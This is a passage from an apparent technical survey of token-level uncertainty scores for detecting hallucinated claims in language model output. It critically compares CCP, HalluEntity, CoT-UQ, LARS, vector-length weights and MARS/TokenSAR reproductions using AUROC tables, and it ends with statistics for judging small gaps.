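
The plain product ranks the right claim as slightly less certain than the wrong one, and CCP reverses the order. In terms of the general weighted formula, CCP gives function words a weight of 0 and other words a weight of 1, but it also replaces the probabilities, which no choice of weights could do.

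CCP works with whole words and builds complete alternatives using beam search, which extends several candidate continuations at once. This avoids only part of the problem of names split into tokens, because a full name such as "Albert Einstein" still counts as two words.

The entailment test runs in only one direction, so a more general word may not count as having the same meaning. For example, someone who studied art did not necessarily study painting. Claims that can be true together cause a more serious problem. If a model writes "He was a pastor" and all its other candidates are occupations he could also have held, the test may label them all neutral. CCP is then 1, however improbable "pastor" was. In examples from Fadeeva and colleagues, the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which human checkers marked false, has an uncertainty of 0.14, lower than the 0.28 for the true claim that Tiger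 Woods is a professional golfer.

NLTK's English stop-word list also contains "not", so CCP discards the uncertainty about "not" in "It is not safe", even though that was most of the sentence's uncertainty.

### The biography experiments

Fadeeva and colleagues asked models for biographies of 100 famous people and limited each biography to 256 tokens. GPT-4 divided the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and matched every claim to words in the original. FActScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia, then marked the English claims as supported or unsupported. Depending on the model, 71% to 89% of the claims were supported.

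The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsupported claims. P(True) is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether its claim is true.

| Score | Mistral 7b | Vicuna 13b | Jais 13b | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Highest entropy in the claim | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
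| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

CCP has the highest AUROC for every model, 0.04 to 0.07 above the next-best score, but an AUROC of 0.58 is a weak basis for telling users which claims to doubt. OpenAI's service supplied only five alternative tokens per position for GPT-3.5-turbo, which may have limited CCP's performance. Cutting the alternatives from ten to five lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02 with Vicuna.

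Human checkers also labelled claims in four languages. CCP again scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.64 in Chinese, 0.68 in Russian and 0.66 for Jais in Arabic. It beat the next-best score by 0.05 for Russian and for Jais, but by only 0.01 for Chinese and for GPT-4's Arabic biographies.

On 100 hand-checked English claims, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78 and FActScore reached 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with a tool that looks facts up. But the sample had only about 30 false claims, so CCP's AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05. FActScore is also at a disadvantage because AUROC measures ranking and FActScore gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

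CCP needs little extra computation. Generating and scoring 100 biographies with Mistral 7b took 18.5 seconds using the plain product and 20.1 seconds using CCP. A smaller entailment model, with 22 million parameters, did just as well and reduced CCP's time to 19.1 seconds. These times exclude the steps in which GPT-4 finds and matches the claims.

### A plain stop-word filter

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested a simple form of relevance weighting by ignoring stop words and changing nothing else. For Vicuna's biographies, this filter lowered the AUROC of the plain product from 0.60 to 0.59, although they write in the main text that it slightly improves the score. The filter raised the AUROC of CCP from 0.63 to 0.66.

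The differences are small compared with the reported spread of 0.03 to 0.05, but they suggest that deleting function words isn't enough. About half of CCP's advantage over the plain product remains when CCP includes function words, so that half must come from regrouping the alternatives. The rest appears only when CCP skips function words, perhaps because an entailment test makes little sense for a word like "of".

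CCP's advantage also seems to depend on scoring claims separately. Vazhentsev and colleagues later applied CCP to whole outputs on the twelve datasets from the RAUQ experiments. For one model, CCP averaged 0.332, below the plain product's 0.357. Focus averaged 0.392 and perplexity 0.385, but perplexity would be slightly ahead without the medical questions in MedQUAD.

### HalluEntity: finding the false words

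CCP's benchmark scores claims, but a user reading a biography may want to see which words are wrong. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, built the HalluEntity dataset to test whether uncertainty scores can find those words. They took 157 ChatGPT biographies that already had lists of facts checked with FActScore. GPT-4o divided each biography into short units and used the facts to label them, and the researchers checked and corrected its labels and divisions. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is supported but the place is not, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as hallucinated.

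The dataset contains 18,785 units, of which 15% are hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues call these units entities, but they also include words such as "he" and "on", which the labelling rules generally treat as correct. A method can therefore do well partly by giving function words low scores.

Yeh and colleagues compared five scores, averaging each over the tokens of a unit. The probabilities come from Llama3-8B. "Best F1" in the table is the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at any threshold, and the last two columns give precision and recall at that threshold.

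| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Best F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Flagging every unit would give an F1 of 0.26. Surprisal and entropy barely improve on that, and CCP's best threshold flags every unit. Focus does much better, but 62% of the units it flags contain no error.

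The top score, Focus, outperformed the second, SAR, with all 17 models that Yeh and colleagues tried. Focus had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.79, and SAR between 0.65 and 0.71. The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of model, and larger models had no clear advantage. Focus scored 0.784 with Llama3-8B and 0.779 with the 70-billion-parameter version. However, all these models were proxies, since none of them had written the biographies. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that using a proxy biases such tests because its probabilities may differ from the original model's.

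SAR missed many false names. It had the lowest rate of false alarms for most kinds of word but also the highest rate of missed hallucinations. Yeh and colleagues attribute the misses to the deletion test. In one biography, deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from the second mention of Santa Cruz left the sentence very similar to the original, so both words got little weight. This example combines the two weaknesses discussed in the section on SAR, duplicate information and names that span several tokens.

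Focus caught most false named entities but also flagged many true ones, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". For other words, it raised few false alarms but missed more errors, because its keyword filter sets many of their scores to zero. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the underlying token scores poorly separate true names from false ones.

It is unclear how much of Focus's lead comes from the filter alone. Nouns, proper nouns and numbers had hallucination rates of 31% to 36%, compared with 12% for prepositions. If a filter kept 90% of the false units and 40% of the correct ones, flagging everything it kept would give an AUROC of 0.75 without using any token probabilities. Yeh and colleagues don't report a filter-only baseline, which would show how much the probabilities add.

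Focus could also benefit from word position. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six, while surprisal tended to be higher at the start. Focus passes uncertainty forward to later words, which helped it find errors late in a sentence but also caused more false alarms there. A score that simply rose through each sentence would also benefit from errors being more common near the end.

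CCP's poor result in HalluEntity is not a fair test of the original method. Yeh and colleagues scored individual tokens and gave the entailment model the preceding context. Fadeeva and colleagues scored claims and supplied only the earlier words of the same claim. When they instead supplied everything before the word in the sentence, CCP's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59. HalluEntity's version also has no rule for function words.

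All five scores performed poorly when errors were rare. The best F1 was about 0.2 for biographies in which fewer than 10% of the units were hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues suggest using the model's internal states as well as its probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in LAFaCT, which first locates the tokens most critical to the facts and then analyses their internal representations.

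### CoT-UQ: keywords in a chain of reasoning

Keyword weighting can also help when a short answer follows a long piece of reasoning. UQAC used attention to trace an answer back to the steps it depended on. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, instead ask the model to pick out the important words itself. The model reasons in numbered steps, lists the keywords in each step and rates their importance to the final answer from 1 to 10. The confidence is then

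c = Σ tₖ p(k) / Σ tₖ

where tₖ is the importance of keyword k and p(k) is its probability. Zhang and Zhang calculate p(k) from the keyword's tokens, using their mean probability, their lowest probability or TokenSAR. The formula averages probabilities instead of logarithms, so one very doubtful keyword has less effect than in LNS. Two equally important keywords at 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.50, while their geometric mean is 0.22.

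The table shows the AUROC (out of 100) for scores based on the lowest token probability, first in the final answer alone and then in each keyword with CoT-UQ. HotpotQA and 2WikiMHQA require combining several facts, and the other three datasets contain mathematics problems.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.3 → 64.4 | 56.5 → 67.2 |
| 2WikiMHQA | 56.8 → 70.0 | 51.3 → 68.1 |
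| GSM8K | 55.0 → 63.1 | 53.8 → 58.6 |
| SVAMP | 54.8 → 60.5 | 55.1 → 58.5 |
| ASDiv | 58.7 → 64.8 | 57.7 → 60.7 |

CoT-UQ improved every result, including those for mean probability and TokenSAR. These gains may not come from choosing keywords, because the baselines score only the final answer, while CoT-UQ also uses the reasoning. In the UQAC tests, including the reasoning was enough to raise the AUROC on GSM8K. Zhang and Zhang report that importance ratings work better than weighting all keywords equally, but they don't compare the keywords with all the reasoning tokens.

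A separate test suggests that keywords can lose necessary context. Zhang and Zhang asked the models to judge their own answers, giving them either the extracted keywords or whole reasoning steps. Keywords worked better for questions that required combining facts, but whole steps worked better for mathematics, where the judgements were sometimes worse with keywords than with no extra information. Many of the mathematical keywords were single digits, which mean little without the surrounding calculation.

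## LARS and other learned scorers

Every method described so far weights tokens by a rule chosen in advance, whether a deletion test, a keyword list or an entailment check. CSL uses labelled answers to choose attention heads, but it still puts the result into the same weighted formula. Learnable Response Scoring (LARS), by Yaldiz and colleagues, replaces the formula with a small language model trained to read an answer together with its token probabilities and predict whether the answer is right.

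### Biased probabilities

The section on MARS described two of Yaldiz and colleagues' complaints about hand-made weights, one about words such as "might" and one about tools that exist mainly for English. They also argue that the token probabilities themselves are biased. They asked Llama2-7b-chat TriviaQA questions and compared its accuracy on different kinds of answer with the average probability of the answer tokens. The model was about as accurate on dates as on people's names, but it gave the date tokens higher probabilities.

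Relevance weights can't correct such a bias, because they only redistribute weight among the tokens of one answer. Suppose a model's right and wrong dates score 0.85 and 0.75, while its right and wrong names score 0.70 and 0.55. The score ranks answers perfectly within each type, but if the four cases are equally common, the AUROC for dates and names together is only 0.75, because a wrong date outranks a right name. To fix this, a scorer has to take the type of answer into account.

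The gap may come more from how dates are tokenized than from dates themselves. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, and the "1" and "9" that open most twentieth-century years are easy to predict even for a model that cannot produce the correct year. This would be the "Shakespeare" problem again, in which the high probability of the second half of a name masks the low probability of the first. Yaldiz and colleagues do not separate the two explanations, but a scorer that takes both the tokens and their probabilities as input could learn to correct for either.

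### How LARS reads an answer

LARS uses RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters. Its input is the question followed by the answer, with each answer token followed by a vector that represents that token's probability. To build these vectors, Yaldiz and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins that each hold the same number of token probabilities from the training answers. Eight bins generally worked best. RoBERTa-base represents each token as 768 numbers, so with eight bins, each has its own block of 96. A probability in the third bin, for example, becomes a vector with equal positive values in the third block and zeros everywhere else.

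This coding is coarse. If an eighth of all tokens have probabilities below 0.40, the lowest bin covers that whole range, and LARS cannot distinguish 0.02 from 0.35. The vectors also don't encode the order of the bins, so the model has to learn it from examples. However, the model can also learn from the examples how to use a probability, rather than being limited to its logarithm.

For the training set, each language model answered about 13,000 questions from TriviaQA and as many from Natural Questions, six times each. This gave about 60,000 distinct answers per dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo marked them as right or wrong and agreed with a human checker in 96% of cases. RoBERTa-base, with one added layer, turns each input into a single number o, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

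loss = −[g ln σ(o) + (1 − g) ln(1 − σ(o))], with σ(o) = 1/(1 + e^(−o))

Here g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a wrong answer, the loss is 2.30 if σ(o) is 0.9 and only 0.22 if it is 0.2. So σ(o), unlike LNS, estimates the probability that the answer is right. It is unclear how accurate this estimate is, because Yaldiz and colleagues report only AUROC and PRR, which measure ranking.

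LARS can represent a wider range of functions than the weighted formula. When the formula's weights are positive and do not depend on the probabilities, a higher probability for any token always raises the score, and each token contributes separately. LARS has neither restriction, so it can lower the score because the model gave "might" a high probability, treat a low-probability date differently from a low-probability name, or ignore the probabilities altogether.

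LARS produces no token weights, so when it gives an answer a low score, a user cannot see which word was responsible. Yaldiz and colleagues list this among its limitations. LARS also limits the length of answers it can score. Every answer token takes up two places in the input, and RoBERTa-base accepts only 512, so a 256-token biography like those in the CCP experiments would leave no room for the question. Adding the probability vector to the token's own vector would halve the space the answer takes up, but this version scored lower.

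### Results with matching training data

The table gives averages over five chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Its first row uses the best of LNS, MARS and TokenSAR for each model. Degree Matrix measures how well the samples agree. Each LARS scorer was trained on answers by the same model to questions from the same dataset. With Llama2-7b on TriviaQA, Confidence has an AUROC of 0.851 with LARS and 0.751 with MARS.

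| Score | Answers needed | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, best hand-made score | 1 | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| SE with equal weights | 5 | 0.798 | 0.728 |
| Degree Matrix | 5 | 0.813 | 0.737 |
| Confidence with LARS | 1 | 0.846 | 0.788 |
| SE with LARS | 5 | 0.851 | 0.782 |

Confidence with LARS uses a single answer and beats plain SE on all five models and both datasets, which Confidence with MARS does not. With LARS, sampling more answers barely improves the results.

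Labelled training data alone doesn't explain LARS's result. Most of the methods it was compared with don't learn from labelled answers, but SAPLMA does. SAPLMA, a classifier that takes the language model's internal states as input, was trained on the same amount of labelled data as LARS and averaged only 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.676 on Natural Questions.

When Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the training set to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, LARS still beat the best hand-made scoring function, and it kept improving as they added more. CSL also needed 1,000 questions, but with only one marked answer per question. If 1,000 questions produced distinct answers at the same rate as the full training set, LARS would need about 4,600 marked answers.

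LARS can be trained on correctness labels from a language model that sees no reference answers. When Llama3-70b judged the answers of Llama3-8b, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.746, and LARS trained on those verdicts reached 0.837. When Llama3-8b judged its own answers, the figures were 0.635 and 0.809. LARS probably beats the judge partly because random errors in the labels average out during training. It also gives a graded score, while the judge answers only true or false, which lowers the judge's AUROC. Both versions of LARS surpass the hand-made scores for a single answer, which reach 0.799 at best. Eccentricity, which compares samples and needs no training, scored 0.853 on Llama3-8b, which contradicts Yaldiz and colleagues' statement that these versions surpass the other baselines.

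### What the text gives away

To find out which inputs LARS relies on, Yaldiz and colleagues trained one version on the question and answer text alone, and another on the probabilities alone. The table gives the AUROC for Llama2-7b on TriviaQA. PE here averages the scores of five samples.

| Method | Text only | Probabilities only | LARS | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.750 | 0.721 | 0.851 | 0.751 |
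| PE | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.842 | 0.736 |
| SE | 0.817 | 0.799 | 0.849 | 0.797 |
| SentSAR | 0.783 | 0.771 | 0.850 | 0.794 |

The text-only scorer receives no information about how certain the language model was, yet it equals MARS for Confidence and beats it for PE and SE. Yaldiz and colleagues call its performance poor and take this as evidence that LARS does not depend on factual knowledge of its own. Its performance is poor compared with LARS, but not compared with the methods that LARS is meant to replace.

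A small text model could reach 0.750 by having some of the answers stored in its weights, detecting hedges and apologies, or learning which questions are hard. Learning which questions are hard can produce a high AUROC by itself. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of the answers right, and the other half are hard, with 40% right. A scorer that only separates easy questions from hard ones, ignoring the answers, has an AUROC of 0.77.

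Such a scorer is still useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but it cannot choose between two answers to the same question. It also goes out of date when a better model can easily answer the questions that used to be hard. Its purpose differs from that of a relevance weight, which is meant to extract more information from the language model's own signals of uncertainty.

Removing the question from LARS's input lowers its AUROC for Confidence only from 0.851 to 0.832. This is weak evidence that LARS relies little on question difficulty, because the prompts asked for one-sentence answers, which often restate the question. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" still shows what the question was. Giving the scorer only the question would be a better test, but Yaldiz and colleagues don't report doing this.

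Difficulty alone can't explain LARS's performance. Adding the probabilities to the text raises the AUROC by 0.10, and the training set contains several answers to each question, some right and some wrong, which a scorer based only on difficulty could not tell apart. LARS's lead over MARS is also 0.10, but the ablation doesn't show where it comes from. Part may come from using the probabilities better, and part from information about the questions that MARS lacks. Combining the MARS score with the text-only score would help to separate the two. The closest published test gives a simple neural network one vector for the whole text plus the list of probabilities. It scored 0.666, less than the probabilities alone, so the network may have trained badly.

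### New models and new questions

LARS loses little performance when applied to a language model other than the one whose answers it was trained on. Yaldiz and colleagues trained a scorer on each of five models' answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then applied each scorer to the answers of all five. The table shows the average AUROC for Confidence.

| Scorer | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
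|---|---|---|
| LARS, trained on the same model's answers | 0.853 | 0.794 |
| LARS, trained on another model's answers | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Best hand-made score | 0.743 | 0.684 |

A scorer transferred from one model to another beat the best hand-made score for every pair of models on both datasets, which supports training LARS once and reusing it. But models of similar size and age probably find the same questions hard, so the result doesn't show that LARS has learned something general about reading probabilities. A test on a much stronger model would give better evidence of that.

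Changing the training questions lowers LARS's performance more. For the four models with published figures, LARS averages 0.847 on TriviaQA when trained on TriviaQA and 0.790 when trained on Natural Questions. The best hand-made scores average 0.746, so LARS loses more than half of its gain over them, and it falls slightly behind SE with equal weights, which averages 0.797. When trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, LARS keeps nearly two thirds of its gain. On WebQA, which was not used for training, a scorer trained on both datasets averages 0.703 over all five models, compared with 0.647 for the best hand-made scores.

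Yaldiz and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between these results mean little. For Llama2-7b, their paper reports TriviaQA scores of 0.841 and 0.858 for two versions of LARS, both trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

A system that rejects uncertain answers needs a threshold, and AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold set on one dataset will work on another. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tested this by setting each threshold on one dataset to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measuring how far the share caught on TriviaQA was from that target. The table averages this error over all targets, for answers by GPT-4o-mini.

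| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| LARS | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

With a threshold set on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, LARS missed its target by 29 percentage points on average, the worst result of the 16 methods tested on that model. The threshold doesn't affect the order of the TriviaQA answers, but the level of the scores changes between datasets. This would happen if the scorer had learned to adjust its scores to the accuracy typical of each kind of question.

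### Other languages

Yaldiz and colleagues machine-translated the TriviaQA questions into Turkish, German and Spanish, had Llama3-8b answer in each language, and trained a new LARS scorer for each. The table gives the AUROC for Confidence.

| Scoring function | English | Turkish | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNS | 0.748 | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.704 |
| MARS | 0.799 | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.728 |
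| TokenSAR | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.761 |
| LARS | 0.872 | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.852 |

LARS clearly leads in all four languages. The figures only partly support the objection to English-only tools. MARS loses most of its advantage outside English and leads LNS by 0.006 in Turkish. But TokenSAR's advantage over LNS is larger in German and Spanish than in English, and only slightly smaller in Turkish.

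LARS also relies on English. RoBERTa-base was trained on English text, and the paper mentions no other base model for these experiments. About 60,000 marked answers per language apparently made up for that. For a language with few speakers online, getting that many marked answers may be harder than finding a similarity model.

### Arithmetic

GSM8K is the hardest transfer test, because the scorer moves from trivia to word problems in mathematics. The table gives the AUROC for Confidence.

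| Model | TokenSAR | LARS trained on trivia | LARS trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.579 | 0.603 | 0.720 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.706 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.738 |

Yaldiz and colleagues write that LARS trained on trivia still outperforms the other scoring functions on every model except Llama3-8b. Their own figures put it behind TokenSAR on three of the five. Two of those gaps, 0.003 and 0.001, are too small to mean anything, and the two methods have the same average, 0.626. On Llama3-8b the trivia scorer is even marginally below LNS. (The paper's appendix prints 0.676 for Gemma-7b instead of 0.576. The PRR is 0.114 in both places, which is lower than TokenSAR's 0.161, so the lower figure is probably the right one.)

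Training on trivia gives no overall advantage in arithmetic, while training on about 8,000 GSM8K problems adds 0.12 on average. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that a scorer adjusted to the names of people and organisations is less suited to numerical answers.

The useful signal may also lie in a different part of the text. For mathematical answers, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compares scores computed from the whole generated sequence with scores computed from only the final answer. The whole-sequence scores had a lower calibration error for every model and dataset, though the confidence intervals overlapped in some cases. Small differences in probability added up over many tokens, and no single stretch of the reasoning was enough to identify wrong answers. A scorer trained on one-sentence trivia answers has had little chance to learn this pattern.

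In longer texts, length itself can also predict errors. UQAC's score depends partly on how many tokens it keeps, so *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) questions whether its better calibration requires the probabilities of those tokens. A similar doubt applies to LARS trained on GSM8K, because its input reveals the solution's length, and Li and colleagues attributed some of their own GSM8K results to wrong answers being longer. Yaldiz and colleagues tested the text-only version on TriviaQA but not on GSM8K, where the test would have been most informative.

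### Scorers built on other signals

Later work has mostly added inputs to the learned scorer. Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, extend LARS to models that use retrieved documents to answer questions about an image. Their method, LeMUQ, calculates the probability of each answer token four times: with the full input, without the image, without the documents, and with the question alone. A RoBERTa model then takes as input each token followed by its four binned probabilities.

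The extra probabilities contain information that can't be recovered by reweighting the original ones. If a model names the Canary Islands as the home of a pictured bird, and the name is just as probable without the picture, the picture contributed nothing to the answer. Binz and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.88 and an average improvement of 3.8%. Most of the gain remained when they changed the retrieval system, but results were mixed when they moved the scorer to a different vision-language model. LARS transferred better between text models, but that success may not extend to other settings.

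*HARMONY* (2025) also works with images and adds the language model's hidden states to the token-level signals, with significant gains over LARS. Like CSL, it cannot be used with models behind a service that returns only text and probabilities. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) presents a detector designed for such services. It needs only the log-probabilities of the ten or so most likely candidates at each position. This is more information than the probabilities-only version of LARS used, which was just the probability of the token the model wrote. The detector takes no text as input, so it cannot use a question's topic to identify it as hard.

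LARS gives each answer a single score. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) also trains on one label per answer, but its detector scores every token, using the language model's internal representation of that token. It is trained with multiple-instance learning, which treats an answer as a bag of tokens that should contain at least one bad token if the answer is wrong and none if it is right. Training uses only the few highest-scoring tokens in each answer. These are the likely errors in a wrong answer and the tokens most easily mistaken for errors in a right one. Unlike LARS, the detector shows users which words led it to flag an answer.

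### Weights from the length of a vector

Hoche and colleagues, whose encoder the section on MARS introduced, also learn from labelled answers but keep explicit weights and the weighted formula. The encoder gives each token a vector hₜ. The average of these vectors, rescaled to length 1, represents the answer, and two answers count as similar if their averages point in the same direction. A token with a long vector pulls the average further towards its own direction. The weight of an answer token is therefore the length of its vector as a share of the total:

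wₜ = ‖hₜ‖ / Σ ‖hₙ‖

If the vector for "Mars" is eight times as long as the vectors for "It" and "is", then "Mars" gets a weight of 0.8 in "It is Mars" and the other two words get 0.1 each.

The encoder is trained without labels showing which tokens matter. To build the training set, Hoche and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 3,160 questions ten times each and used a judge model to compare the answers with the references. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example contains two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question, and training continues until the two right answers are more similar to each other than a right answer is to the wrong one, by at least 0.2. Since the wrong answer often repeats most of the wording of the right ones, the encoder has to give long vectors to the words that differ.

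This design avoids the problem with difficulty because all three answers in an example belong to the same question, so the encoder can't separate them by learning that the question is hard. The encoder also takes no token probabilities as input. Its weights can be applied to any language model, and none of the six models tested had contributed to its training. However, explicit weights have the same limits as the weighted formula, including its failure to account for a "might" generated with high probability or for the bias towards dates.

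Hoche and colleagues checked the weights on 232 correct TriviaQA answers by Mistral-7B that each contained exactly one accepted form of the reference answer. The token with the largest weight fell within the reference answer in 72% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a token picked at random. This is the most direct evidence so far that learned weights tend to be largest on the words that answer the question. However, the check covers only correct answers. A scorer also has to give a large weight to the false name in a wrong answer, which is harder to check because there is no reference to match.

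The weights multiply the entropy at each position, not the surprisal of the generated token, although the abstract refers to log-likelihoods. They raise the average AUROC from 0.640 with equal weights to 0.678 across 18 combinations of model and dataset, nine of which include images. The table shows the text datasets.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.720 → 0.800 | 0.659 → 0.774 | 0.628 → 0.734 |
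| WebQuestions | 0.641 → 0.694 | 0.615 → 0.680 | 0.511 → 0.592 |
| HotpotQA | 0.785 → 0.730 | 0.704 → 0.688 | 0.725 → 0.679 |

The gains on TriviaQA are large for a method that changes only the weights. The TriviaQA prompts set no limit on answer length, so the answers contained a lot of filler that the weights could discount. Hoche and colleagues do not compare their weights with those of TokenSAR or MARS, so it is unclear whether weighting by vector length works better than weighting by deletion. Using the same encoder to compare 20 sampled answers, instead of to weight the tokens of one, gives a mean AUROC of 0.759.

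The paper describes the reweighting as a strict improvement, but on HotpotQA it lowers the AUROC of all three models. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance for Qwen2.5-7B, but not for Mistral-7B. Because HotpotQA answers depend on several facts, a model may have high uncertainty about an intermediate fact but low uncertainty about the conclusion it draws from that fact. An encoder trained to separate final answers would give less weight to the words that state the intermediate fact.

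## Do the gains hold on other models and datasets?

Yaldiz and colleagues measured LNS, MARS and TokenSAR again on five chat models, as baselines for LARS. The results for MARS were much weaker than the original ones. Careless implementation by a rival team can't explain this, because all six researchers behind MARS took part.

### MARS and TokenSAR on chat models

The prompts asked for precise, short, one-sentence answers and contained no worked examples, unlike the prompt in the original MARS experiments. The test sets had about 9,000 questions from TriviaQA, 3,500 from Natural Questions, 6,000 from WebQA and 1,000 from GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC for Confidence, first averaged over the five models and then for Llama2-13b-chat alone.

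| Dataset | LNS | MARS | TokenSAR | LNS, Llama2-13b | MARS, Llama2-13b | TokenSAR, Llama2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.728 |
| Natural Questions | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.648 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| WebQA | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.602 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| GSM8K | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.562 | 0.636 |

MARS still helps on TriviaQA, but its average gain is about half of what Bakman and colleagues reported. On WebQA the gain almost disappears. On Llama2-13b-chat, MARS scores below LNS on all four datasets, and PRR also falls on all four, although the base version of that model showed the largest gain in the original experiments. Overall, MARS scores below LNS in six of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, whereas it did better in all 45 of its original comparisons.

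The drop on Llama2-13b-chat also appears with LN-PE, which averages over five samples instead of scoring only the most likely answer. There, MARS is 0.023 below equal weights on WebQA and 0.012 below on GSM8K, though it is 0.003 ahead on TriviaQA.

TokenSAR does much better. For Confidence, it beats LNS in all 20 combinations by AUROC and in 19 of them by PRR. The exception is Gemma-7b on GSM8K, where the printed PRR for LNS is 0.370. This is probably a copying error, because the LARS row has the same value and MARS, with nearly the same AUROC as LNS, has a PRR of 0.099.

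TokenSAR also beats MARS in 16 of the 20 combinations and ties with it in one. This weakens the argument about the Burj Khalifa answer, in which TokenSAR gave the name too little weight because it deletes one token at a time. The objection may be right about that answer but matter little across thousands of ordinary ones.

Yaldiz and colleagues don't explain the drop on Llama2-13b-chat. The three scores use the same answers and token probabilities, and TokenSAR gains 0.073 over LNS on TriviaQA with that model, so the problem must be the weights MARS assigns rather than weighting itself. Half of each MARS weight is uniform, so the other half must be misleading enough to pull the score below LNS. One possible cause is the small model that imitates the deletion test, since it learned from the answers of other language models. Running the full test with BEM on the same answers would show whether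 the imitation or the test itself is at fault.

### When the score also compares samples

Relevance weights barely improve semantic entropy (SE). On the three question-answering sets, switching from equal weights to TokenSAR changes the average AUROC of SE by at most 0.004, and switching to MARS changes it by at most 0.003. The change for any single model is at most 0.012, and the largest changes are decreases with MARS. The effects are also small in other languages. For Llama3-8b on TriviaQA in Turkish, German and Spanish, TokenSAR raises the AUROC of SE by 0.003 to 0.005, while MARS leaves it unchanged or lowers it by 0.002.

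In the same experiments, Yaldiz and colleagues also ran SentSAR with equally weighted means, a comparison missing from the original work on SAR. This separates the effect of relevance weights from that of length normalisation.

| Score | TriviaQA | WebQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-PE | 0.696 | 0.643 | 0.574 |
| SentSAR with equal weights | 0.782 | 0.686 | 0.619 |
| SentSAR with TokenSAR weights (SAR) | 0.793 | 0.688 | 0.629 |

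Comparing the samples adds between 0.043 and 0.086, and relevance weights then add 0.011, 0.002 and 0.011. So comparing the samples contributes at least four times as much to SAR as the weights do.

Yaldiz and colleagues do not report results for the simplest score, the unnormalised product of token probabilities, so the fact that TokenSAR consistently beats LNS doesn't establish that it also beats the product. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, TokenSAR did better than the product on CoQA and Natural Questions and slightly worse on TriviaQA.

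### How large a gap has to be

Many of these differences are a few thousandths. To judge them, one needs to know how much an AUROC would vary if the researchers drew a fresh set of questions. For n right and n wrong answers and an AUROC of A, a standard approximation is

variance ≈ [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). At an AUROC of 0.70 with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. The variance is then about 0.000135 and the standard error about 0.012. A 95% interval around 0.70 runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.72.

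Comparing two scores on the same answers is more precise, because an unusually hard set of questions hurts both. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates and both have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is

SE(difference) = SE × √(2(1 − r))

If each score has a standard error of 0.012 and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.005, so a gap has to reach roughly 0.01 before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two scores were independent, the gap would have to reach 0.03. The correlation is likely to be high when two scores differ only in their weights, but papers seldom report it. A reader who has the scores for individual questions can avoid assuming a correlation by resampling the questions with replacement many times and recalculating the difference each time.

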